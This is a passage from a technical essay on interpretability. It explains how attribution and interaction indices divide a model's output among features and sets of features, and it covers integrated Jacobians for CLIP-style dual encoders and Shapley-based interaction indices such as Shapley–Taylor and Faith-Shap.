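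A deeper objection is that the baseline may not represent absence. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models have no such baseline and that such methods may not suit them. What counts as a pure interaction also depends on the baseline. At $(2,2)$, the synergies of $x_1x_2$ for the sets $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ are $0$, $0$ and $4$ from a zero baseline, but $1$, $1$ and $1$ from the baseline $(1,1)$.

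Gevaert and Saeys list other ways to remove a feature, such as averaging the output over the feature's distribution or retraining the model without it. They prove that each way of removing features gives its own additive decomposition, and that every valid additive decomposition comes from some way of removing features. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we remove a feature from $x_1x_2$ by averaging over it. The average output is $1/4$, and at $(1,1)$ the two features and the pair also get $1/4$ each. These three scores add up to $3/4$, the difference between the output and its average, so this decomposition is as complete as the synergies but explains a different quantity.

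### The cost of scoring every set

A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ synergies, and calculating them all takes $2^n$ model evaluations. That is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. For the 10,000 pixels of a small image, the number has more than 3,000 digits.

Computing a single synergy takes far fewer evaluations, because a set of size $s$ needs only $2^s$ outputs. All single features and pairs of the small image require about 50 million evaluations. However, their synergies sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ only if the synergies of larger sets sum to zero. To remain complete, interaction indices limited to small sets must therefore reassign the synergies of larger sets to the small ones.

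A complete list can also be hard to read. Extend XOR to $n$ features, so that the output is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. When all of them are on, each non-empty set of size $s$ has the synergy $(-2)^{s-1}$. With 10 features, the output stays between 0 and 1, but the synergy largest in magnitude is $-512$. The synergies of the 1,023 non-empty sets sum to zero because the output is 0 when an even number of features are on.

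### Synergies as integrals over a box

For smooth functions, a synergy is also an integral of a mixed derivative. Take two features and suppose that $f_{12}$ is continuous. Integrating it over the rectangle between baseline and input gives

$$\int_{x_1'}^{x_1}\!\int_{x_2'}^{x_2} f_{12}(s,t)\,dt\,ds = \int_{x_1'}^{x_1}\bigl(f_1(s,x_2) - f_1(s,x_2')\bigr)\,ds,$$

and the remaining integral equals

$$f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1',x_2) - f(x_1,x_2') + f(x_1',x_2').$$

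This is the synergy of the pair, calculated from the four corners of the rectangle. Any other features stay at baseline. For $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, the mixed derivative is $2x_2$, whose integral over the unit square is 1. For XOR it is $-2$ everywhere, so the integral is $-2$. IH uses the same derivative but evaluates it only along the diagonal of the rectangle.

A method that divides up this integral thus satisfies a different kind of completeness, whose target is the four-corner difference. The two targets differ by the main effects:

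$$f(x) - f(x') = \sigma_{\{1\}} + \sigma_{\{2\}} + \sigma_{\{1,2\}}.$$

For XOR at $(1,1)$, the four-corner difference is $-2$, while the output does not change at all.

For larger sets, each further integration likewise replaces a derivative with a difference between input and baseline, so if the mixed derivative is continuous, the synergy of $S$ is the integral of that derivative over a box with $2^{|S|}$ corners. For $3x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the mixed third derivative is 3, so the triple gets 3. The function $\tfrac43(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - \tfrac13(x_1+x_2+x_3)$ has the same IH matrix but no synergy for the triple. Its three pairs get $4/3$ each and its three single features get $-1/3$ each, which again adds up to 3.

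The corners can also belong to whole groups of features. Divide the features into two blocks, $a$ and $b$, with baselines $r_a$ and $r_b$. The difference

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

is then the sum of the synergies of all sets that contain at least one feature from each block. The subtraction removes every synergy that lies entirely within one block.

### Integrated Jacobians for dual encoders

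Two blocks are the natural description of a dual encoder, a model that compares two inputs. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a well-known example. One network turns an image $a$ into a list of numbers $g(a)$, called an embedding, and another turns a caption $b$ into an embedding $h(b)$ of the same length. The similarity score is their dot product,

$$f(a,b) = \sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b).$$

Finding which words match which parts of the image requires scores for pairs with one feature from each input. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) derives such scores for models that compare two sentences using the same encoder. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2025) extends them to CLIP.

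The derivation begins with the four-corner difference, which factorizes because neither encoder sees the other's input:

$$\sum_k\bigl(g_k(a) - g_k(r_a)\bigr)\bigl(h_k(b) - h_k(r_b)\bigr).$$

Each bracket is a change in one output of one encoder, so completeness of IG applies to it. For the image encoder,

$$g_k(a) - g_k(r_a) = \sum_i (a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}, \qquad J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\bigl(r_a + t(a-r_a)\bigr)\,dt.$$

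The matrix $J^a$ is the integrated Jacobian, named after the matrix of first derivatives that it averages. The caption encoder has its own matrix $J^b$. Multiplying the two expansions gives one term for each pair of features, and these terms form the attribution matrix:

$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\Bigl(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Bigr)(b-r_b)_j.$$

Its entries sum to the four-corner difference by construction. The two integrals are separate, so it is enough to evaluate 50 points per encoder instead of all 2,500 combinations. Möller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Vision-Language Similarities in Dual Encoders with Feature-Pair Attributions*, the first version of the CLIP paper, that this step requires strictly separate encoders. The product form doesn't hold in a model that lets the image and the caption interact earlier.

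The rows also satisfy a form of completeness. Row $i$ sums to the IG attribution of image feature $i$ for the function $f(a,b) - f(a,r_b)$, which is the image's similarity to the caption minus its similarity to the reference caption.

In the simplest case, $g(a) = a$ and $h(b) = b$, with both inputs at 1 and both references at 0, the matrix $A$ has a single entry, 1. IH would give the pair only half of this product. With more features, the entries of $A$ are not synergies. If $g(a) = a_1a_2$ and $h(b) = b$, the only synergy is three-way, and $A$ divides it equally between the pairs $(a_1,b)$ and $(a_2,b)$. The total contains only interactions between the two inputs, but how they are divided among pairs depends on IG.

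### When the sum approximates the similarity score

Rearranging the four-corner difference shows exactly how far the sum is from the similarity score:

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij} - f(a,b) = f(r_a,r_b) - f(a,r_b) - f(r_a,b).$$

For CLIP, the reference image is black and the reference caption consists of padding tokens, which fill short texts out to a fixed length. Moeller and colleagues assume these references are uninformative, so that all three terms on the right are close to zero and the sum approximates the score. One can test this assumption for any image and caption by evaluating the model three more times.

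The assumption fails for sentence encoders. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) measured the three terms on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs. The similarities between sentences and padding references were within 0.1 of zero in 85.8% of cases, but the similarity between the two references was at least 0.9 in 93.3% of cases. The matrix therefore sums to about $f(a,b) + 1$. For two sentences with a similarity of 0.5, two thirds of the total comes from the similarity between the padding references, and the matrix does not show which entries contain it.

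The 2023 method avoids the problem by changing the model. It subtracts the reference's embedding from every other embedding, so the reference maps to zero and all three terms vanish. With a dot product, the new score is the four-corner difference of the old model. The sum is exact because the method redefines the score, and Möller and colleagues then fine-tune the model to make the new score a good measure of similarity. In 2023, this lowered the best adjusted model's rank correlation with human judgments from 0.876 to 0.859. A 2024 version using cosine similarity (the dot product of embeddings scaled to length 1) reached 0.875, compared with 0.878 for an unmodified model with the same training.

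The move to cosine similarity needs more care than the 2024 paper gives it. A zero vector has no direction, so it cannot be scaled to length 1. Möller and colleagues answer that the numerical path starts one step away from the reference, so it never reaches the zero vector. That avoids dividing by zero, but the scaled embedding still does not shrink to zero near the reference. Suppose an encoder has the single output $e(x) = x$ and the reference is 0. After scaling, the output is 1 for every positive $x$, so its derivative and all attributions are zero, although two positive inputs have a similarity of 1. The sum is exact if we calculate the attributions for the dot product and then divide them by the lengths of the two final embeddings.

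With an exact target, any remaining error comes from the numerical integration. Möller and colleagues measured this error in 2023 for attributions to the hidden layers of a sentence encoder. With 50 integration points, the sum for layer nine differed from the score by 0.005 on average. For layer seven, it took 1,000 points to reach an error of 0.002, and for layers closer to the input, the error had not begun to converge at 2,500 points. In another model of the same depth, the error was only 0.01 even for attributions to the input representations.

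The 2024 paper also compared the exact model's attributions with the approximate attributions of its unmodified counterpart. For sentence pairs with similarity scores above 0.75, the rank correlation at layer eleven averaged 0.81. For all pairs with scores above 0.5, it fell to 0.60 at layer ten and 0.40 at layer nine. The highest-ranked entries agreed better, but the two methods did not agree for very dissimilar sentences. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two fine-tuned models rather than from the reference terms. A survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), describes the correlation as sufficient, but these results support that description only for layers near the output.

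### What the attributions reveal about CLIP

Moeller and colleagues used the attributions to test whether CLIP connects words with the right parts of an image, an ability known as grounding. They used photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects, selected the word for one object in the caption, and examined that word's scores across the image. With OpenAI's model on about 3,500 image–caption pairs from the COCO dataset, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the correct box in 79.0% of cases. The best competing method, Interaction-CAM, achieved 54.6%.

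Interaction-CAM uses the same formula but sets the references to zero and evaluates each Jacobian only once, at the input. It is the counterpart of multiplying the gradient by the input, and its scores generally do not sum to the four-corner difference. The comparison therefore favors integrating along a path. But like IH's ranking tests, this test does not depend on the scale of the scores.

Grounding varied widely between models and types of object. A model trained on the public LAION dataset placed the highest score inside the box in 63.3% of cases, and in 83.2% after fine-tuning on COCO captions. Before fine-tuning, on average, 92% of the positive scores for "sheep" fell inside the box, compared with 7% for "snowboard". About half of the worst failures involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.

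When an image contained two different objects, the score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch therefore often lowers the similarity CLIP computes between the image and the caption. All these scores are for hidden representations near the output of each encoder. There, the representation of each patch or word also contains information from its neighbors, so the scores do not strictly belong to the original pixels and words.

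### Predicting where people look

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) used integrated Jacobians to model eye movements. In a classic 1999 experiment, people looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. When they heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before the speaker mentioned it. "The boy will move" had no such effect, because the scene contained several movable objects.

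Shankar and colleagues applied four CLIP models to the 18 original scenes. At each point in the sentence, they added up the attributions of the words so far and measured how strongly these favored the target object. Before the sentence named the object, verbs like "eat" favored it by 0.267 more than verbs like "move", on a scale where the positive attributions for an image sum to 1. After the sentence named the object, the difference fell to 0.033 and was no longer significant. They excluded a fifth model because it gave the target objects negative attributions.

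Shankar and colleagues' study does not depend on completeness. They state that the scores sum to the similarity, but then set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest because this worked best among the options they tried. They also cite the 2024 comparison as a reason to ignore the reference terms, although that comparison concerned sentence encoders and found weak agreement at some layers.

A more serious problem is that they calculated the attributions only once, for the complete sentence. CLIP's text encoder processes words from left to right, so the representation of "eat" contains no information about "cake". But the integrated Jacobian describes how the embedding of the whole sentence responds to "eat", and that response can depend on later words. The apparent anticipation may therefore come partly from the word "cake". Repeating the calculation on sentences cut off after the verb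 would test this.

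## Completeness for interactions in cooperative games

An interaction index limited to sets of at most $k$ features, often pairs, can be complete only if it divides the synergies of larger sets among the smaller ones. Game theory has several rules for doing this, and they can give different results even in a game with three players.

In the language of games, features are players and $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the players in $S$ take part. The unanimity game $u_T$ pays 1 if every member of $T$ takes part, and 0 otherwise. It is the simplest pure interaction, and every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the synergies from the Möbius transform as weights:

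$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{T\neq\emptyset}\sigma_T\,u_T(S).$$

A linear index's scores on the unanimity games $u_T$ determine its scores on every other game. Such an index is complete exactly when its scores on each $u_T$ sum to 1, because the synergies of the nonempty sets sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

The running example is the unanimity game with three partners, who earn 1 if all of them join and nothing otherwise. The only synergy in this game is among all three partners, and at order 2 the triple has no score of its own.

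### The Shapley interaction index

The indices all build on the discrete derivative, which for two players is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = \bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T)\bigr] - \bigl[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\bigr] - \bigl[v(T\cup\{j\}) - v(T)\bigr].$$

The discrete derivative $\Delta_{\{i,j\}} v(T)$ measures what players $i$ and $j$ add to a group $T$ together, beyond what each adds to it separately. When $T$ is empty, it is the synergy of the pair. For a larger set $S$, $\Delta_S v(T)$ is the synergy that $S$ would have if the players in $T$ were already present.

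The oldest of the indices is the Shapley interaction index. Murofushi and Soneda proposed it for pairs in 1993 and Michel Grabisch extended it to larger sets in 1997, according to Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*. For a pair,

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

The weights come from random orders, as they do for the Shapley value. To score a pair, we merge $i$ and $j$ into one player, shuffle the resulting $n-1$ players, and average the discrete derivative at the set of players that precede the merged pair. In the three-partner game, the derivative is 1 if the third partner comes first and 0 otherwise, so the pair's score is $1/2$. A single player's score is its Shapley value, here $1/3$.

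The recursive axiom distinguishes this index. For a pair $i, j$, it requires the score to equal the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ always takes part, minus the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ never does. With partner 2 always present, partners 1 and 3 play a two-player unanimity game, which is worth $1/2$ to partner 1. Without partner 2, partner 1 earns nothing, so the difference is again $1/2$. As Ridaoui and colleagues recount, Grabisch and Marc Roubens proved in 1999 that linearity, symmetry, a dummy axiom, efficiency for single players and the recursive axiom together determine the index.

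Critics find the recursive axiom technical and suspect that its main purpose is to make the index unique. Gevaert and Saeys therefore prefer a replacement called reduced partnership consistency. A partnership is a group that changes no payoff unless all its members are present. The axiom requires a partnership's interaction score to equal the value the partnership would have as a single player. In the example, partners 1 and 2 form a partnership. Merging them into one player gives a two-player unanimity game with partner 3, so the score is again $1/2$.

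The Shapley interaction index is not complete. In the example, the three players get $1/3$ each and the three pairs get $1/2$ each, so the scores sum to $5/2$, but the total payoff is 1. The players' Shapley values already sum to 1, so completeness would require the pair scores to sum to zero. In a unanimity game with $t$ members, the glued pair comes last among $t-1$ players with probability $1/(t-1)$, which is the pair's score. There are $t(t-1)/2$ pairs, so all the scores together sum to $1 + t/2$. This sum depends on $t$, so dividing all scores by a constant cannot make the index complete in general.

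According to Gevaert and Saeys, game theorists wanted to divide the payoff fairly among the players, and the interaction scores were extra information about who works well together. The scores were not intended to add up, because it would make no sense to pay two players individually and then again as a pair. Gevaert and Saeys argue that in machine learning it does make sense to assign part of a model's behavior to a group, because the effect of a feature alone is separate from the effect of a combination.

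### Shapley–Taylor and the proof of completeness

The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues replaces the recursive axiom with completeness. It also averages over random orders of the players. In each order, a set with fewer than $k$ members gets its synergy, which is its discrete derivative at the empty group. A set of exactly $k$ members gets its discrete derivative at the group of players who come before all of them.

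To prove completeness, it is enough to show that in any one order the scores for a unanimity game $u_T$ sum to 1. For a group $W$ that contains no member of $S$, the discrete derivative $\Delta_S u_T(W)$ is 1 if $S$ lies inside $T$ and $W$ supplies all the other members of $T$. Otherwise it is 0. There are then two cases:

- If $T$ has fewer than $k$ members, then $T$ itself gets 1. Every other set smaller than $k$ gets 0 because $W$ is empty and cannot supply missing members. Sets of size $k$ do not fit inside $T$, so they get 0 as well.
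- If $T$ has at least $k$ members, all sets smaller than $k$ get 0. A set of size $k$ gets 1 only if it lies inside $T$ and all other members of $T$ come before it. Exactly one set meets this condition, the last $k$ members of $T$ in the order.

The sum is 1 in both cases. By linearity, the scores for any game sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ in every order, and averaging over orders preserves the sum.

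In the three-partner game at order 2, the last two partners to arrive get the whole payoff as a pair. Each pair is equally likely to be last, so each pair gets $1/3$ and single partners get 0. In general, each subset of size $k$ in a synergy of $t$ players gets a share of $1/\binom{t}{k}$.

Gevaert and Saeys note that because completeness holds in every order, it still holds if some orders are more likely than others. For instance, if partner 1 always came first, partners 2 and 3 would get everything as a pair. They leave open whether every probabilistic index that satisfies completeness and the interaction distribution axiom comes from some mixture of orders.

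The interaction distribution axiom distinguishes Shapley–Taylor. Under this axiom, in a unanimity game on $T$, every proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ members has a value of zero. The dummy axiom gives zero to any set with players outside $T$. If $T$ has $k$ or more members, only its subsets of size $k$ can then have nonzero values. Symmetry makes those values equal, and completeness makes them sum to 1. Together with linearity, these axioms uniquely determine the index.

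### Recursive Shapley and Faith-Shap

Recursive Shapley applies the Shapley value to itself. Each application divides $u_T$ equally among the $t$ members of $T$, so at order 2 every ordered pair of members gets $1/t^2$, including each member paired with itself. If $T$ has three members, each member gets $1/9$ for its pairing with itself and each unordered pair of distinct members gets $2/9$. These scores sum to 1 over the three members and three pairs.

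This division rule replaces a distinguishing axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Recursive Shapley is the only linear index that follows it. They also criticize the index because it assigns part of a synergy to smaller sets even when the number of players in the synergy doesn't exceed the order. In a two-player unanimity game, the pair gets only $1/2$ and each player gets $1/4$. Their augmented version assigns every synergy of up to $k$ players to its own set and uses the recursive rule only for larger ones. In the three-partner game at order 2, both versions give the same values.

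*Faith-Shap*, by Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, starts from prediction. The scores serve as coefficients, and the predicted payoff of a group is the sum of the scores of all sets of up to $k$ players inside it. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that minimize the weighted squared error over all groups. It requires the predictions for the empty group and the full group to be exact, and the second of these conditions is completeness. A group of size $s$ has a weight proportional to

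$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

which at order 1 yields the Shapley value. The distinguishing property is faithfulness, meaning that the scores solve some regression of this form. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one such index also satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and completeness.

In the regression for three partners, symmetry gives every partner the same score $a$ and every pair the same score $b$. Completeness requires $3a + 3b = 1$. Groups of one and groups of two have equal weight and actual payoffs of 0, and their predicted payoffs are $a$ and $2a + b = a + \tfrac13$, respectively. The regression therefore minimizes $a^2 + (a+\tfrac13)^2$, which gives $a = -1/6$ and $b = 1/2$.

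The published formula agrees. For a set $S$ of size $s \le k$, the score is

$$\sigma_S + (-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom{k}{s}\sum_{T\supset S,\ |T|>k}\frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+s}}\,\sigma_T.$$

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) prints the same expression. In the example, $k=2$ and the only nonzero synergy is that of the triple, which is 1. A pair gets

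$$\frac24\cdot 1\cdot\frac{\binom22}{\binom44} = \frac12,$$

and a single player gets

$$-\frac13\cdot 2\cdot\frac{\binom22}{\binom43} = -\frac16.$$

The four indices divide the three-partner game as follows:

| Index | Each player | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

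Faith-Shap predicts $-1/6$ for one partner and $1/6$ for two. Shapley–Taylor predicts 0 and $1/3$, which is exactly right for one partner but further off for two, and its total squared error is twice Faith-Shap's.

*TT-FSI* (2026) points out that the Faith-Shap regression fits perfectly if a game has no synergies among more than $k$ players. The Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor scores then both equal the synergies. The two indices can differ only in how they divide synergies among more than $k$ players.

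### The multilinear extension

A single polynomial connects these indices to integrated gradients. Suppose that each player $i$ takes part with probability $z_i$, independently of the others. The expected payoff is

$$g(z) = \sum_{S\subseteq N} v(S)\prod_{i\in S}z_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-z_i) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{T\neq\emptyset}\sigma_T\prod_{i\in T}z_i.$$

The second form follows from linearity, because the expected payoff of $u_T$ is the probability that all members of $T$ take part. This function is the multilinear extension of the game. It agrees with $v$ when every $z_i$ is 0 or 1, and no variable has an exponent above 1.

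Write $g_i$ and $g_{ij}$ for its first and second partial derivatives, and $g_i(u)$ and $g_{ij}(u)$ for their values at the point $(u,\dots,u)$ on the diagonal. Applying IG to $g$, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 g_i(u)\,du.$$

For a unanimity game with $t$ members, $g_i(u) = u^{t-1}$ for each member, so the integral is $1/t$, which is the member's Shapley value. By linearity, IG on the multilinear extension gives the Shapley value of every game, a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972.

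For a more direct explanation, suppose each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, so that the players arrive in a random order. If player $i$ arrives at time $u$, each other player is already there with probability $u$, so $g_i(u)$ is player $i$'s expected contribution on arrival.

IG applied to the model itself can still differ from the Shapley value, because $g$ uses only the model's outputs at points where each feature takes either its input or its baseline value. For the running example $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the extension is $z_1 + z_1z_2$, which lacks the exponent that makes IG's shares differ from the Shapley values.

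### Four weights on the same derivative

The second derivative $g_{ij}(u)$ is the expected discrete derivative of the pair when each other player is present with probability $u$. Each of the four indices scores a pair by averaging this quantity along the diagonal with its own weight:

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1 w(u)\,g_{ij}(u)\,du.$$

In a unanimity game with $t$ members, $g_{ij}(u) = u^{t-2}$ for any two members, so one integral gives the pair's share:

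| Index | Weight $w(u)$ | Pair's share of a $t$-player synergy | Score of player $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | $1$ | $1/(t-1)$ | $\int_0^1 g_i(u)\,du$ |
| Shapley–Taylor | $2(1-u)$ | $2/(t(t-1))$ | $g_i(0)$ |
| Recursive Shapley | $-2u\ln u$ | $2/t^2$ | $\int_0^1(-\ln u)\,g_i(u)\,du$ |
| Faith-Shap | $6u(1-u)$ | $6/(t(t+1))$ | $\int_0^1(4-6u)\,g_i(u)\,du$ |

For $t = 3$, the shares are the pair scores found above. The Recursive Shapley weight is the weight $-u\ln u$ from Integrated Hessians, counted once for each of the two ordered pairs. The Shapley–Taylor weight comes from Taylor's theorem with integral remainder, so its first-order terms are evaluated at the baseline. Tsai and colleagues derive the Faith-Shap weight, a beta density, in *Faith-Shap*. For the constant weight, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that $g_{ij}(u)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-2$, so its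 values at $n-1$ points determine the integral exactly.

The weights show which groups count most in each index. Shapley–Taylor emphasizes interactions in small groups, because $2(1-u)$ is largest when few others are present. The Faith-Shap weight peaks at $u = 1/2$ and is zero at $u = 0$ and $u = 1$. The Recursive Shapley weight integrates to $1/2$ and the other three to 1, so only Recursive Shapley assigns a pair half of its two-player synergy instead of all of it.

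### Which weights preserve completeness

Let $h(u) = g(u,\dots,u)$, so the total to divide is $h(1) - h(0) = \int_0^1 h'(u)\,du$. Since $g$ contains no squared variables, $h''$ is twice the sum of $g_{ij}$ over all unordered pairs. The pair scores therefore sum to $\tfrac12\int_0^1 w(u)h''(u)\,du$, and the single-player scores must sum to the remainder.

One way to arrange this is to define each single-player score as a remainder, as with second-order gradient methods, but with the Shapley value $\phi_i$ in place of IG:

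$$m_i = \phi_i - \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}.$$

The total is then correct for any weight. Because $\sum_{j\neq i}g_{ij}(u)$ is the derivative of $g_i(u)$, integration by parts turns the definition into

$$m_i = \tfrac12 w(0)\,g_i(0) - \tfrac12 w(1)\,g_i(1) + \int_0^1\bigl(1+\tfrac12w'(u)\bigr)g_i(u)\,du.$$

For Shapley–Taylor, $w(0) = 2$, $w(1) = 0$ and $w' = -2$. The integral is zero, which leaves $g_i(0)$, the payoff of player $i$ alone minus that of the empty group. For Recursive Shapley and Faith-Shap, the boundary terms are zero and the formula gives the first-order scores in the table. In the three-partner game, the Faith-Shap score is $\int_0^1(4-6u)u^2\,du = -1/6$, which matches the earlier value. All three indices are therefore row complete with respect to the Shapley value, which agrees with the general theorem of Baniecki and colleagues.

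With the constant weight, the formula gives $m_i = \phi_i + \tfrac12 g_i(0) - \tfrac12 g_i(1)$. But the Shapley interaction index gives player $i$ only $\phi_i$, without the two $g_i$ terms, so its total is too large by $\tfrac12(h'(1) - h'(0))$. With three partners, $h(u) = u^3$ and the excess is $3/2$.

Completeness thus depends on the weight and the single-player scores together. If the single-player scores are the Shapley values, only a weight of zero gives completeness for every game. If they are the payoffs of players acting alone, the only weight that gives it for any number of players is $2(1-u)$.

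Keeping the constant weight and correcting the first-order scores produces an index called n-Shapley values. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) describe it in *SHAP-IQ* as a complete version of the Shapley interaction index. For three partners, it gives $1/2$ per pair and $-1/6$ per player, as Faith-Shap does. For four partners, it gives $1/3$ per pair and $-1/4$ per player, while Faith-Shap gives $3/10$ and $-1/5$.

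### The dispute over larger interactions

Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap are both complete, so completeness doesn't show which is better. They reflect different views of what a single player's score should mean.

Dhamdhere and colleagues want scores below the top order to describe interactions of exactly that size. Only the top order collects what is left over, and raising $k$ reduces this mixing at the price of a longer explanation. They use the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$ with features that are present or absent. One would expect main effects of 1 and an equal division of $c$ among the pairs, they argue, and Shapley–Taylor gives exactly that. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, which inflates the interaction. After the correction for completeness, each main effect becomes $1 - c/6$, which is negative for large $c$ although adding a feature always raises the output.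 (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, but its own definition yields $1 - c/6$.)

This argument predates Faith-Shap but applies equally to it, because Faith-Shap gives the same scores, $c/2$ and $1 - c/6$. Another of their objections also applies to Faith-Shap. In a three-player majority game, which has value 1 if at least two players join, they find it unreasonable that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero. For each pair, $g_{ij}(u) = 1 - 2u$, and any weight symmetric about $1/2$, including Faith-Shap's, averages this to zero. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair $1/3$ and each player zero.

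Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor leaves out most of what a player does. In their example, 11 people work on a task. One person alone earns nothing, and a group of $s \geq 2$ people earns $s - p\binom{s}{2}$, where $p$ is the chance that two people fail to cooperate. They think it is reasonable for individual scores to be near 1 and pair scores near $-p$, because each person adds one unit and each pair subtracts $p$.

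| Index at order 2 | Player, $p=0.1$ | Pair, $p=0.1$ | Player, $p=0.2$ | Pair, $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With $p = 0.2$, all 11 people together earn zero. Shapley–Taylor's scores are then all zero, so they predict a payoff of zero for every group. A group of five actually earns 3, and Faith-Shap predicts about 2.9. One person alone earns 0, which Shapley–Taylor predicts exactly, while Faith-Shap predicts 0.95.

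Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap have opposite signs at $p=0.1$ because they weight the discrete derivatives differently. A pair's discrete derivative is $1.9$ when no one else is in the group, $-1.1$ when one other person is, and $-0.1$ when two or more are. Shapley–Taylor puts $2/11$ of its weight on the empty group, which is enough to make its average positive. Faith-Shap puts only $1/22$ there, so its average is negative. Neither sign is an error, since the two people need each other to start the task but get in each other's way afterwards, and a single number can't show both effects.

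In a second example with the same structure, eleven relatives can each build a wind turbine. The first costs nothing, so one builder earns 3, while $s\geq2$ builders earn $2s - 2\ln(s+1)$, with growing returns as more join. (The paper's displayed payoff has the wrong sign on the logarithm, but its scores match this version.) Tsai and colleagues report a player score of 3 and a pair score of $-0.29$ for Shapley–Taylor, and 1.20 and 0.07 for Faith-Shap. They expect a positive interaction because the returns grow, but the negative score also reflects a real drop in earnings, since two builders together earn only 1.80, less than one earns alone.

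These examples favor Faith-Shap for predicting the payoffs of many groups from a short list of scores, but its coefficients are harder to read one at a time. In the three-partner game, a player scores $-1/6$ although no partner lowers the payoff, and the score makes sense only together with the two pair scores of $1/2$. Shapley–Taylor suits the question of what each player achieves alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that assigning the synergies of larger groups to the top order is useful for finding strong interactions of size $k$, while a recursive method puts more emphasis on all sizes up to $k$. Fumagalli and colleagues say it is still an open question how the Shapley value should be extended to interactions.

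The indices also differ in how many model evaluations it takes to estimate them. On movie reviews cut to 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 evaluations to bring the average squared error of Faith-Shap's pair scores below 0.001. They needed 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. Part of this gap comes from the estimators, since Tsai and colleagues solved a regression for Faith-Shap but sampled random orders for the other two. Fumagalli and colleagues later introduced a sampling method for all these indices that uses every model evaluation to update every score. Its estimates for Shapley–Taylor and n-Shapley values add up to the correct total even when the individual scores are inaccurate, but its estimates for Faith-Shap do not, although the exact index is complete.

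## Keeping interactions out of main effects in gradient methods

For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians (IH) assigns $1/2$ to the pair and $1/4$ to each feature alone, although neither feature has any effect without the other. Assigning part of a pure interaction to smaller sets of features is called leakage. Completeness does not rule it out, because the attributions still sum to the correct total.

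Leakage undermines the usual interpretation of the diagonal terms. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of feature $i$ after subtracting its interactions with all other features. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each feature's IG attribution of $1/2$ comes entirely from the interaction, but the subtraction removes only $1/4$ and leaves the other $1/4$ in the main effect. Butler and colleagues introduce $3x_1x_2$ as the prototype of an interaction, yet at the same point their second-order scores give each feature a main effect of $3/4$. Their simulation could not detect this leakage because they compared their scores with the explanation of a perfectly estimated function, which leaks in the same way.

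### Where the leak comes from

For a model that is a pure interaction of a set $S$ of at most $k$ features, the order-$k$ version of the baseline test requires every smaller subset of $S$ to score zero. The product $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction of two features, so a method of order 2 must give each single feature a score of zero. IH fails the test because it gives them nonzero scores.

The failure is never small for a monomial in two features. By the monomial rule, the main effects together receive

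$$\frac{m_1^2 + m_2^2}{(m_1+m_2)^2}$$

of the term. This fraction is smallest when the exponents are equal, and even then it is $1/2$. For $x_1x_2^2$ it is $5/9$.

Baniecki and colleagues trace leakage to how nested methods move the features. The IG attribution of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ is $x_1x_2/2$. When IH applies IG to this function, it moves both features from baseline to input together, so $x_1$ gets half the credit for an increase that also depends on $x_2$. Holding $x_1$ at its input value during the second step would prevent this. Only the change in $x_2$ would then raise the attribution of $x_1$ from 0 to $1/2$, so $x_2$ would get all the credit.

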